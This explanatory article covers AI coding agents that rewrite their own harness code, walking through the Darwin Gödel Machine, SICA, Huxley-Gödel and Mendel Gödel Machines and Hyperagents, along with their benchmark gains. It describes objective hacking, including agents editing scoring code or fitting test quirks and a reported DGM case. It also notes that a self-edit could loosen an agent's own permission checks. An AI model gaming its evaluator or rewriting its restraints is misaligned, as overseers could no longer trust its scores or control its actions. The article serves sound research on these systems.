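# AI agents that rewrite their own source code: what they gain, what the changes cost to maintain, and whether to study or forbid them

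## What is an agent's own source code, and what changes when the agent can edit it?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, such as reading files, running commands, searching the web or sending messages. The result of each action affects what it does next. Coding agents, a common kind, write and repair software. They are software themselves, so they can edit their own source code, and several research groups have built agents that do this. If an edit is saved, the agent's next run uses the edited code.

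When people say an AI "rewrites itself", they can mean changes to different parts of an agent. These changes differ in what they affect and in how easily a person can check them, so this section starts by describing the parts of one agent.

### The parts of a coding agent

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, divide an agent into a language model and a harness. The model is the trained neural network that produces the agent's text and decisions. Its weights, the numbers inside it, hold what it learned in training. The harness is the ordinary program code around the model, which runs the agent's tools, memory, permissions and message routing. Some papers call it a "scaffold". An agent's own source code, in the sense that matters here, is the code of its harness.

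The prompt is the text that the harness sends to the model, including a system prompt of standing instructions. A tool is an operation, such as running a command, that the harness carries out when the model outputs a request for it. The programmer Simon Willison describes a coding agent on his blog as a model, a system prompt and tools in a loop, and says these are most of what it takes to build one.

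In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, Claude Fable 5 is the model and Claude Code 2.1.232 is the harness. The user controls them separately, picking the model with one option and updating the harness with a different command. The operating system sits below both and runs programs such as a project's tests.

Harnesses vary enormously in size. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) maps the source code of eleven harnesses onto the same seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety controls, coordination of several agents, and ways to extend the program. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines, while production systems run to a million. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on a standard bug-fixing test fall in the same range as those of far larger systems. The extra code mainly provides safety, recovery from errors,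 cost control and room for extensions. An agent that edits its own harness may therefore be changing a couple of pages of Python or a large commercial product, where much of the code exists to restrain the agent.

Some programs that contain a model, such as those that follow a fixed series of steps, don't meet this definition. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires an adaptive loop, tools, context chosen in response to what the agent observes, and control at runtime, such as asking for confirmation before a destructive action.

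### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. If a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, the permission rules, any instructions from the user's own files, the current folder and, last, the user's request. The permission rules describe the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it, and specify when the agent must ask before running a command.

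The harness sends all this to the model, which outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, the output is a request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can happen hundreds of times, until the model ends the turn by producing a message for the user instead of another tool call. The user's next message starts a new turn, with the conversation so far in the prompt. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, when the conversation grows past a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

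Harness code determines what the model receives at every step, what happens to its output, and which commands run immediately or wait for approval. These controls have gaps even before anyone edits the code. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. An agent with write access to its harness could change both its working methods and its restraints in a single edit.

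### The layers an agent might change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at time *t* as *A*ₜ = (*θ*ₜ, *Σ*ₜ), where *θ* is the model's weights and *Σ* is everything around the model. It divides *Σ* into prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as routing and safety constraints. An agent can make lasting changes to any of these.

Suppose an agent keeps calling a calendar tool with dates in the wrong format, and those calls all fail. An edit at any layer might fix the problem.

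| Layer | A possible edit | What the edit can reach | How a person can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Save a note that the calendar wants year, month, day | Later tasks in which the harness retrieves the note and the model follows it | Read the note |
| Prompts and skill files (written procedures that the harness loads when relevant) | Add the date rule to the standing instructions | Every model call that includes the text, if the model complies | Compare the new text with the old |
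| Added tools | Write a small program that converts the date and then calls the calendar | Calls that go through the new program | Read the program and test it by itself |
| Core harness code | Insert a check that corrects or rejects bad dates before any tool runs | Every tool call, whatever the model outputs | Read the changed lines and test the whole agent |
| Model weights | Train the model on corrected calls | Potentially any output, on unrelated tasks too | Compare the old and new models in controlled tests |

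Edits in the first two rows are text-only adaptation, in which the agent changes its prompts, skill files or stored memory but not its program code. In code self-modification, the agent changes the source code of its own harness so that later runs use the changed version. Edits in the core-code row clearly qualify, but the surveys differ on added tools. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups them with memory and skills as "assets", whereas *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts a new or revised tool as an executable change. Wei and colleagues give more weight to the role of the edited material than to its format, so a script that only reorders existing operations counts as a text change. Tidying stored memories is also a text change, but rewriting the function that manages them is a code change.

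It also matters whether a change lasts beyond the current job. Live-SWE-agent, one of the systems that Zhou and colleagues survey, writes new tools during a repair job, mainly for later steps of that job. If the next job starts without those tools, the agent has improvised without changing its harness.

There are real examples of edits at every layer. GitHub Copilot's memory stores each fact about a project with a citation to its source and rechecks the fact against the current code. Google's Gemini CLI holds proposed memories and skills until the user has reviewed them. Wei and colleagues relay a simulated office test of added tools, in which Codex wrote its own programs to look up and summarize spreadsheet data. Codex made 3 tool calls on the first task instead of 13, but the task took 54.9% longer because Codex had to build the tools first. A separate series showed savings from the second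 task onward, but its figures for the first task do not match, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, report a change to the core code of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works through chat channels. The MOSS system diagnosed why the assistant was returning half-finished answers and passed the editing to a separate coding agent, which changed three files, adding 177 lines and removing one. One part of the change adds a hint to certain tool results, and another blocks a particular pattern of batched commands before they run. Agent-RLVR, another system in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, changes the model's weights instead. It uses test results to find failed coding attempts, obtains guided second attempts, and trains the model on pairs of successes and failures.

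In practice, text and code differ in when an edit takes effect. Zhou and colleagues point out that a lesson in a skill file helps only if the harness retrieves it and the model acts on it. A check in the harness applies whenever execution reaches that line, so a bad check does more harm than a bad lesson. Zhou and colleagues conclude that deeper changes influence more decisions and become harder to attribute or reverse.

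The depth of a change is only a rough guide to its danger, though. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates an agent's edits to its own system prompt as high risk and the writing of new skills as medium, though both are text. The rating makes sense because the system prompt is part of every call to the model. Shallow changes can also be hard to undo. If an agent has used a defective skill to write others, deleting it leaves its errors in those skills.

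Wei and colleagues see ease of inspection as an advantage of changing text and code rather than weights. People can read text and code and compare versions line by line, while tracing a difference between two sets of weights can take additional experiments. This advantage is real but easy to overrate, because a reviewer can read 177 new lines in a few minutes and still not know how they interact with the rest of a large program.

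Zhou and colleagues list fourteen commercial products as of September 2026. Eleven retain only assets such as memory and skills. The other three change the harness, though one of them is counted partly for announced features. None of the fourteen publicly offers to update a model's weights from a customer's code.

### Three practices that share a name

"Self-improving AI" can mean that an agent edits its harness, that a company uses models to build its next product, or that a model changes its own weights.

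When an agent edits its harness, the model's weights stay the same, but the model works with different tools, context or rules. Any gain comes from better use of abilities the model already had, and restoring the old code removes that gain.

A company that sells a coding agent may have models write much of the next release. Its engineers decide what to build and review each pull request, a proposed code change, before anyone merges it. Customers get the result as an ordinary update, and the copy that wrote the code does not change itself. A release process like this can use AI at every step without meeting Wei and colleagues' definition of harness self-evolution. Their definition allows human approval, but it requires that the system build its revisions from feedback on its own runs, load the accepted ones in later runs, and remain able to make more.

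The last boundary is between the harness and the model. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights examined its own failures and wrote new values into a copy of those weights, with no training run. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems the model had not seen. This is self-modification in a strong sense, though it changed none of the harness code.

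### Versions, tests and forks

Research systems usually make many edits in succession. They start from a human-written version, called the seed agent, and produce changed copies of it. An evaluator, the tests and scoring code that determine whether to keep a changed agent, grades each copy. Many systems store earlier versions in an archive and make new ones from any of them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. (It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected reward.) Storing a version in the archive does not mean deploying it to users. Zhou and colleagues note that a low scorer may be worth storing because it contains an idea that a later version can use.

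Some papers call the part that does the work the task agent and the part that proposes changes the meta agent. *Hyperagents* (2026) defines a meta agent as one whose only task is to modify existing agents and generate new ones. One program can fill both roles.

The evaluator needs protection from the agent it grades. In the framework of Wei and colleagues, a candidate may revise its own internal checks but cannot touch the final assessment. Otherwise the cheapest way to a higher score would be to edit the scoring code. That would be a case of objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. An agent can also do this with the evaluator intact, by fitting itself to the quirks of the tests. Researchers therefore use held-out tasks, which the agent never sees while it is changing. Even these wear out: Wei and colleagues warn that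 a hidden set no longer gives independent evidence once a system has used it repeatedly to choose among candidates. (The word "harness" can mislead here. Barbaste and colleagues point out that an evaluation harness wraps around a whole agent to test it, while an agent harness wraps around a model to make it act.)

Outside the laboratory, a vendor or project usually maintains an agent's code and keeps changing it. Its official version is called upstream, and a separately changed copy that no longer follows upstream automatically is called a fork. If a user's agent rewrites part of its harness, the user now runs a fork, and someone has to combine the private changes with each official update or go without the update. Submitting the change upstream as a pull request may avoid this work, if the project accepts it. When a change goes wrong, the program can be returned to the last version known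 to work, which is called rollback. MOSS does this automatically if the new version fails its health checks after a restart. Rollback restores the program but doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done, such as sending an email.

People disagree about whether agents should be allowed to edit their own source code. A user whose agent can do so need not wait for the vendor to add a missing feature or fix a recurring fault, and Cai and colleagues add that some faults are in code that changing the prompt cannot fix. But every private change has to be maintained, and people may lose track of what their agent runs, including its permission checks. Some people would forbid the practice for these reasons, while others would study it under safeguards. The evidence so far does not settle the dispute. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that systems can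 retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Supporters of a ban may see this as a reason to impose one now, before much depends on the practice, while researchers may see it as a chance to learn more first.

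## How does a coding agent rewrite itself, and how much does it gain?

An agent that can edit its own harness must still decide which edit to make and whether to keep it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses test results for this instead of the Gödel machine's proofs. In 80 rounds of editing and testing, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) raised its best score on one widely used test from 20.0% to 50.0%. Later systems have kept this loop and changed mainly how the search picks an agent to edit and what evidence the editor receives.

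Nearly all the results come from two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench gives an agent a real code repository and a description of a problem in it, then uses hidden tests to check the agent's fix. Most researchers use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks that human reviewers judged solvable. Polyglot has 225 tasks in six programming languages, and most require a solution in a single file.

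### One generation of the Darwin Gödel Machine

DGM starts from a deliberately simple seed agent, a model with two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, writes all the self-modifications and attempts the SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini attempts the Polyglot tasks.

Each generation begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. For an agent with score *α* (a fraction between 0 and 1) and *n* children that can still edit code, the appendix by Zhang and colleagues gives:

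*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (*α* − 0.5)))

*h* = 1 / (1 + *n*)

*w* = *s* × *h*

The agent's chance is its weight *w* divided by the total weight of all eligible agents, meaning those with scores below 100%. The term *s* follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a score of 50%, and *h* is a bonus for agents that the search has not yet explored much. Here is the calculation for three invented agents:

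| Agent | Score *α* | Working children *n* | *s* | *h* | Weight *w* | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 11% |

Agent A has the best score, but its four children reduce its weight to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, so B is almost three times as likely as A to become the next parent. Even C has about a one in nine chance. If A had no children, its chance would be 61%.

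A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent. It receives the harness code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted repair, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It must propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not a fix that would help only with a particular repository. It writes the proposal as a GitHub issue, the kind of problem description that SWE-bench uses.

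The parent receives this issue as an ordinary coding task, except that the repository is its own, and its edits produce a new agent. "Rewrites itself" is only partly accurate, because the parent writes the code but o1 decides what to change. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, but they see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent do its own diagnosis. Because o1 is given the private tests, answers could also leak into the harness. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of memorized tests, although a separate DGM experiment produced a case of objective hacking.

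The new agent takes its tests in stages, which saves money on agents that fail early. On SWE-bench it first attempts 10 tasks, to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. Only an agent that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to another 140. The Polyglot runs stop after the 50-task stage.

An agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even when it scores below its parent. DGM discards the others, and there are many of them: only 51.3% of the agents generated on SWE-bench kept basic editing ability. The low scorers in the archive turned out to matter. The line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two versions, at rounds 4 and 56, that did worse than their parents. (The rules for choosing parents and running the archive sit outside the code that the agents can edit.)

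### What DGM gained, and where the gain came from

DGM's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about level with the 51.0% that OpenHands scored on the same 200 tasks. As of April 2025, OpenHands was the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced. On Polyglot, DGM's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

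The edits behind these gains would be familiar to any programmer. One let the agent view a range of lines and replace a specific string, whereas the seed agent had to view and overwrite whole files. Another had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose among them. A third checked the agent's repair before submission. If the repair was empty or changed only test files, the harness reset the repository, gave the model a note on what had gone wrong, and tried again, up to three attempts in all.

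To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions with a part removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The seed agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the second row, which is the most informative, agents in the archive still accumulate changes, but the agent that writes those changes never improves. This version still gained 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench, and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of DGM's improvement came from repeated editing and testing by an unimproved editor. The rest fits the idea of an agent getting better at rewriting itself. So does the share of usable offspring, which was 51.3% with improving editors and 32.5% with the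 fixed one.

One weakness of these comparisons is that the versions had equal numbers of rounds but unequal budgets. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, while a run with the fixed editor, or with no archive, cost about $10,000. Another weakness is that runs this expensive are hard to repeat, so the repeats come from Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The ten-point gap to the fixed editor looks large beside that spread. Most of the money goes on testing. Running 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $350, compared with $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini. The better agents DGM found also tended to cost more to run than the seed.

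### Building on the best version so far

The third row of the table imitates SICA, the system described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025). In SICA, the best agent so far always makes the next edit. It reads the archive of earlier versions and their results, picks an improvement and writes it into its own code. Because the agent does its own diagnosis, SICA fits the phrase "rewrites itself" more closely than DGM does.

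"Best" in SICA takes account of cost and speed as well as accuracy:

*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

Cost per problem counts toward an agent's utility up to $10, and time counts up to 300 seconds. At 300 seconds, the system stops the agent and halves its utility for that problem. An agent that scores 60% at $2 and 120 seconds per problem gets a utility of 0.65. One that scores 70% at $5 and 240 seconds gets 0.525, so SICA would build on the quicker, less accurate agent.

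In the best-known result, from Robeyns and colleagues, an agent's score on a fixed random subset of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. This was a single run of 15 iterations that cost about $7,000. The score rose unevenly, reaching 47% at iteration 9, falling to 27% by iteration 13, and peaking at 53% at iteration 14. The last version scored 51%. Gains on other tests in the same run were small. On LiveCodeBench, a set of problems like those in programming competitions, the score went from 65% to 71%.

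Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that their five-minute limit may have pushed the seed agent's score below what its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could otherwise achieve. Much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. The seed agent could only overwrite whole files, and it soon wrote itself tools that change selected lines. Under a tight limit, faster editing lets the agent finish tasks it would otherwise run out of time to solve. That helps a user who is waiting, but it is different from solving problems that the model could not solve before. At iteration 9 the agent also added a tool that uses the structure of Python code to find where a function or variable is defined.

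In a separate run on two tests of mathematics and science, SICA's scores barely improved. The o3-mini model alone scores 87% and 79% on them, while the complete agent averaged 76%. The main agent often passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted a model that already reasoned in its own way. A harness can hinder a capable model, and the best change might then be to remove part of the harness.

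Always building on the best agent also hampers the search. Robeyns and colleagues noticed that a run that began with a poor idea tended to produce variations on it. DGM's comparison supports this concern. When it always edited the best agent, it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, about ten points less than when every agent in the archive had a chance of being edited.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

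DGM spreads its choices more widely than SICA, but it still treats a high score as a sign that an agent is worth building on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, dispute this. Suppose one edit makes an agent attempt every task three times and submit the best attempt. Its score goes up immediately, but its code is no easier to improve. Another edit gives a second agent a better way to search large codebases, including its own. Its score may hardly change at first, but its later self-modifications become more reliable. A search guided by scores would favor the first agent and might never test the second one's descendants.

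The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore evaluates a whole family. A clade, in biology, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define the clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, of an agent *a* as

CMP(*a*) = E[ max *U*(*a*′) ], taken over every agent *a*′ in the clade of *a* when the search ends,

where *U* is an agent's true success rate and E stands for the expected value. In words, it is the score to expect from the best member of the family once the budget has run out. (This form assumes that the search can identify its best agent at the end.) Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, knowing the true CMP would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions about which changes to accept. The setting assumes that only the final agent's score counts and that tests can be repeated without affecting each other.

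Nobody can know the true CMP while the search is still going on, so HGM estimates it from the tests so far:

estimated CMP(*a*) = tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent P passes 6 of 10 tasks, but its two children pass only 2 of 10 each. The estimate for P's clade is 10/30, or 33%. Agent Q passes 4 of 10, and its children pass 6 and 7, so the estimate for its clade is 17/30, or 57%. P is the better agent on its own, but HGM is more likely to make its next edit to Q.

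HGM chooses by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a range of plausible success rates, then picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few test results has a wide range, so HGM sometimes picks it despite a mediocre record. The ranges narrow towards the end of the budget, when less time remains to use what exploration finds.

HGM also separates testing from editing. In DGM and SICA, every new agent goes through a batch of tests as soon as it is created. HGM runs one task at a time on whichever agent looks most worth testing, so it can stop testing a new agent that keeps failing. It creates another agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this rule allows a tree of about 55 agents.

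Wang and colleagues checked the underlying claim using finished searches. For each agent, they compared the number that had guided the search with the best score the agent's descendants achieved. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for DGM, 0.444 for SICA and 0.778 for HGM, after they removed the test results that would have given HGM the answer. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, HGM's lead on SWE-bench is modest (0.512, against 0.406 for DGM and 0.444 for SICA), but its lead on Polyglot is wider (0.873, against 0.357 and 0.274). An agent's own score is only a weak guide to how well its descendants will do. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a later system that chooses agents by the same clade measure.

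Solving tasks and improving an agent are thus separate abilities to measure. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for self-improvement claims, draws the same distinction and includes one direct trial, from a system called AIDE². An agent discovered by automated search and an agent engineered by people each served as the improver three times, from the same starting point. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, which AIDE²'s developers call inconclusive.

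A direct comparison gave SICA, DGM and HGM 800 task attempts each. All three started from DGM's seed agent, which scored 40% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 wrote the edits and the smaller GPT-5-mini attempted the tasks. SICA reached 50.0%, DGM 53.3% and HGM 56.7%, but SICA's score reflects only 360 attempts, because it then ran into repeated errors. HGM used 517 hours of processor time, compared with 1,231 for DGM. This time saving is more convincing than HGM's lead in score, which is a difference of only two tasks over DGM.

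A larger HGM run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 attempts. It started with a stronger seed agent and raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. No human-designed agent using GPT-5-mini had scored that high on the public leaderboard. The 8-point gain is much smaller than DGM's 30 points, partly because the seed had fewer flaws.

### Learning from other agents' attempts

HGM improved the choice of which agent to edit. Two systems from 2026 changed the information given to the editor. In DGM and HGM, an edit is normally based on one failed attempt by one agent, although the archive holds hundreds of attempts by other agents.

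*Group-Evolving Agents* (February 2026) uses a group of agents as the unit of evolution instead of a single parent. Members of the group share their experience, so an idea found in one branch can reach the others without a common descendant. The method reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for earlier self-evolving methods.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's family tree and its rules for choosing agents, but also gives the editor comparisons. The system (MGM) sometimes shows the agent a single failure, as HGM does. At other times it shows the agent two of its own attempts on different tasks, so that it can look for a recurring weakness, or shows it how an agent from another branch handled the same task. No code passes between the branches, so the agent under repair has to work out what the other one did better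 and write its own version.

Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. A harness has many parts, each either right or wrong, and a task succeeds only if all the parts it depends on are right. After one failure, any part the task used could be at fault. If the task used five parts and one is faulty, an editor choosing at random finds the fault one time in five. If a second task also fails, and the two tasks share only the faulty part and one other, the chance rises to one in two. A successful attempt by another agent can also rule out parts. The argument holds only if the failures have a common cause and the model can recognize it in long logs. In simulations where the comparisons gave no better diagnosis, MGM performed about the same as HGM.

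The main experiment gave HGM and MGM the same seed agent, the same open-weight model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), 200 task attempts and 24 edits. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the seed scored 68.3%, HGM 73.3% and MGM 78.3%. On Polyglot, the seed scored 50.8%, HGM 77.9% and MGM 93.2%. MGM scored 93.3% on the full set of 225 Polyglot tasks. Its SWE-bench run took 96 hours on eight H100 GPUs and its Polyglot run took 40 hours, about as long as HGM's. Unlike o1 in DGM, the agents had no access to private tests or their results during the search.

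MGM's lead on Polyglot is large, but the experiment does not show what causes it. Liu and colleagues found that MGM reached 79.7% without the comparison of an agent's own attempts and 74.6% without the comparison between branches. The second score is slightly below that of HGM, which makes neither comparison. This is probably because single runs vary by several points, since seeing more of its own failures is unlikely to make an agent worse at repairing itself. Liu and colleagues say that cost limited the number of runs. They also note that better evidence does not guarantee a correct or maintainable edit.

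### What the scores measure

The HGM and MGM experiments use the same 60 SWE-bench tasks as DGM's first two stages. DGM's appendix lists 35 from Django, a framework for building websites, and 25 from Sphinx, a documentation tool. DGM's additional 140 tasks add only one more project, the astronomy library Astropy. A harness that suits the layout and testing conventions of two Python projects can therefore do well in all these comparisons. One task is worth 1.7 percentage points, so MGM's five-point lead over HGM on SWE-bench is three tasks. If the 60 tasks were a random sample of the full benchmark, a score of 50% would have a standard error of about 6.5 points.

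Selecting the best agent also biases its reported score upward, because the search tests dozens of agents on the same tasks and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. On Polyglot, DGM's winning agent scored 38.0% on the tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes those tasks. Luck or overfitting inflated the 38.0% score. Still, if the agent's results on the search tasks stayed the same, it solved about 29% of the other 175 tasks, about twice the seed agent's 14%.

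HGM's results are similar. Wang and colleagues took the agent from their 500-task run and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the 93 tasks that overlap with SWE-bench Verified. It solved 40.1% of the remaining 207 tasks, and its seed solved 34.8%. That is a gain of 5.3 points, compared with 8.2 on the tasks used in the search. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved one task fewer than HGM's agent with the same model. This is good evidence that automated search can match careful human design on this kind of problem, but no evidence that it does better.

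If an evolved harness contains generally useful tools, it should also help a model that played no part in its development. The results vary a great deal:

| Harness and benchmark | Model during the search | New model | Seed agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| DGM, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
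| DGM, Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| DGM, Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| MGM, SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| MGM, SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

Zhang and colleagues read all four DGM rows as evidence that the improvements generalize. The SWE-bench rows support that conclusion, but the Polyglot rows offer little support. On Polyglot, a harness that more than doubled o3-mini's score raised each Claude model's score by little more than one point. Perhaps it mostly corrected weaknesses particular to o3-mini.

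The biggest gains in the table also call for caution, because the seed harnesses seem to have held the stronger models back. With DGM's seed agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than the smaller o3-mini, and with MGM's, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than the lighter Flash version. A gain of 30 or 40 points over such a seed shows that the evolved harness is far better than a poor one. HGM started from a stronger seed and gained less, which suggests that a company whose engineers have already tuned a harness to its model should also expect a smaller gain.

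Gains also transfer unevenly to other kinds of task. The agent that DGM evolved on SWE-bench doubled the seed's score on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%, but the one it evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. When Liu and colleagues moved their Polyglot harness to tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which has larger and harder repositories, the score rose from 16.7% to 26.7%. With HGM's harness, the score on the same tasks fell to 13.3%, even though that harness had gained 27 points on Polyglot. A large gain on one benchmark is a weak guide to how an agent will perform on others. All these tests use short, well-defined coding problems, and they do not measure whether a self-modified agent is pleasant to work with or whether its code will still be manageable after a year of such edits.

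The scores from 2025 are out of date. Before any self-modification, the seed agent in the MGM experiment solved 68.3% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, more than the 56.7% HGM reached on the same tasks after a full search in 2025. The newer model probably accounts for most of the difference, so waiting for a better model would have raised the score more than the search did. But the two kinds of gain can add up, since MGM gained another ten points through self-modification.

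SWE-bench Verified has also lost much of its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped considering it a useful measure in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure distorts a comparison between a seed agent and its descendants less than it distorts the scores themselves, because the same model has seen the same problems in both cases. Faulty tests are a more serious problem for self-modification, because a search that keeps whatever passes will also keep habits that happen to satisfy a wrong test, and later versions of the agent will inherit them.

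## Can an agent also improve the way it improves itself?

The systems described so far rewrite coding agents and test them on coding tasks. An agent that gets better at repairing Django will probably also get better at repairing its own harness, because both jobs involve reading a codebase, finding what is wrong and changing it. But if the agent's job is to predict whether a conference will accept a research paper, an edit that improves its predictions doesn't make it better at reading logs, diagnosing faults or writing Python, so it is no better at modifying itself in the next round.

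DGM also has a diagnosis step that never improves. In this step, o1 proposes the next change using a prompt that people wrote for coding benchmarks. Researchers could build another agent to improve the step, but that agent would need another to improve it, and so on without end. *Hyperagents* avoids this regress by making the editing procedure part of the program that the agent edits.

### One program for both jobs

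A hyperagent contains the task agent and the meta agent in a single codebase, and the meta agent may change any of it, including itself. *Hyperagents* runs such programs through DGM's loop of selection, editing and testing, and calls the combined system DGM-H. In the seed hyperagent, the task agent makes one call to the model and returns the reply. The meta agent has tools for running shell commands and editing files, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left. The meta agent decides what to change, so there is no longer a separate diagnosis by o1.

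In the main experiments, the agents cannot change the model, the task data, the evaluator, the number of iterations or the rule for choosing parents. That rule is DGM's formula, except that the S-shaped curve is centered on the average score of the three best agents instead of on 50%, so the standard rises as the archive improves. These limits keep the runs comparable and prevent an agent from changing its own scores. With them in place, DGM-H can improve how it writes changes but not how the search chooses which agents to build on.

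### Results outside coding

The researchers ran each method five times and reported medians with 95% confidence intervals. The general design's score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (interval 0.231 to 0.280), using the same models and 80 iterations as DGM. DGM started higher, at 0.142, and reached 0.307. The general design did about as well as DGM, which was built for coding, but no better.

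This result has also come closest to being replicated. In *MetaShare*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rebuilt DGM-H from their own code and got a median of 0.28 over five runs, though they used a newer model as the meta agent. They did not rerun the other domains and copied those scores from the original.

In the other main experiment, each run lasted 100 iterations and covered two jobs at once. For paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether the conference accepted it. For robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behavior during training. The agents practiced by writing a reward for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that gets the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives scores on test tasks the agents never saw during the search.

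| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H, seed's meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customized by hand for each job | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
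| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Most of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 could come from a repair to the output format. The seed agent scored zero on paper review because its replies did not have the required format. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so accepted and rejected papers must be about equally common, and a coin toss would score about 0.5. The lead of 8 points over the existing human-designed reviewer is a better measure of what the search added, though it rests on 100 test papers. The score also measures agreement with past decisions rather than the quality of a review, and the researchers did not control for the possibility that the model had memorized public outcomes.

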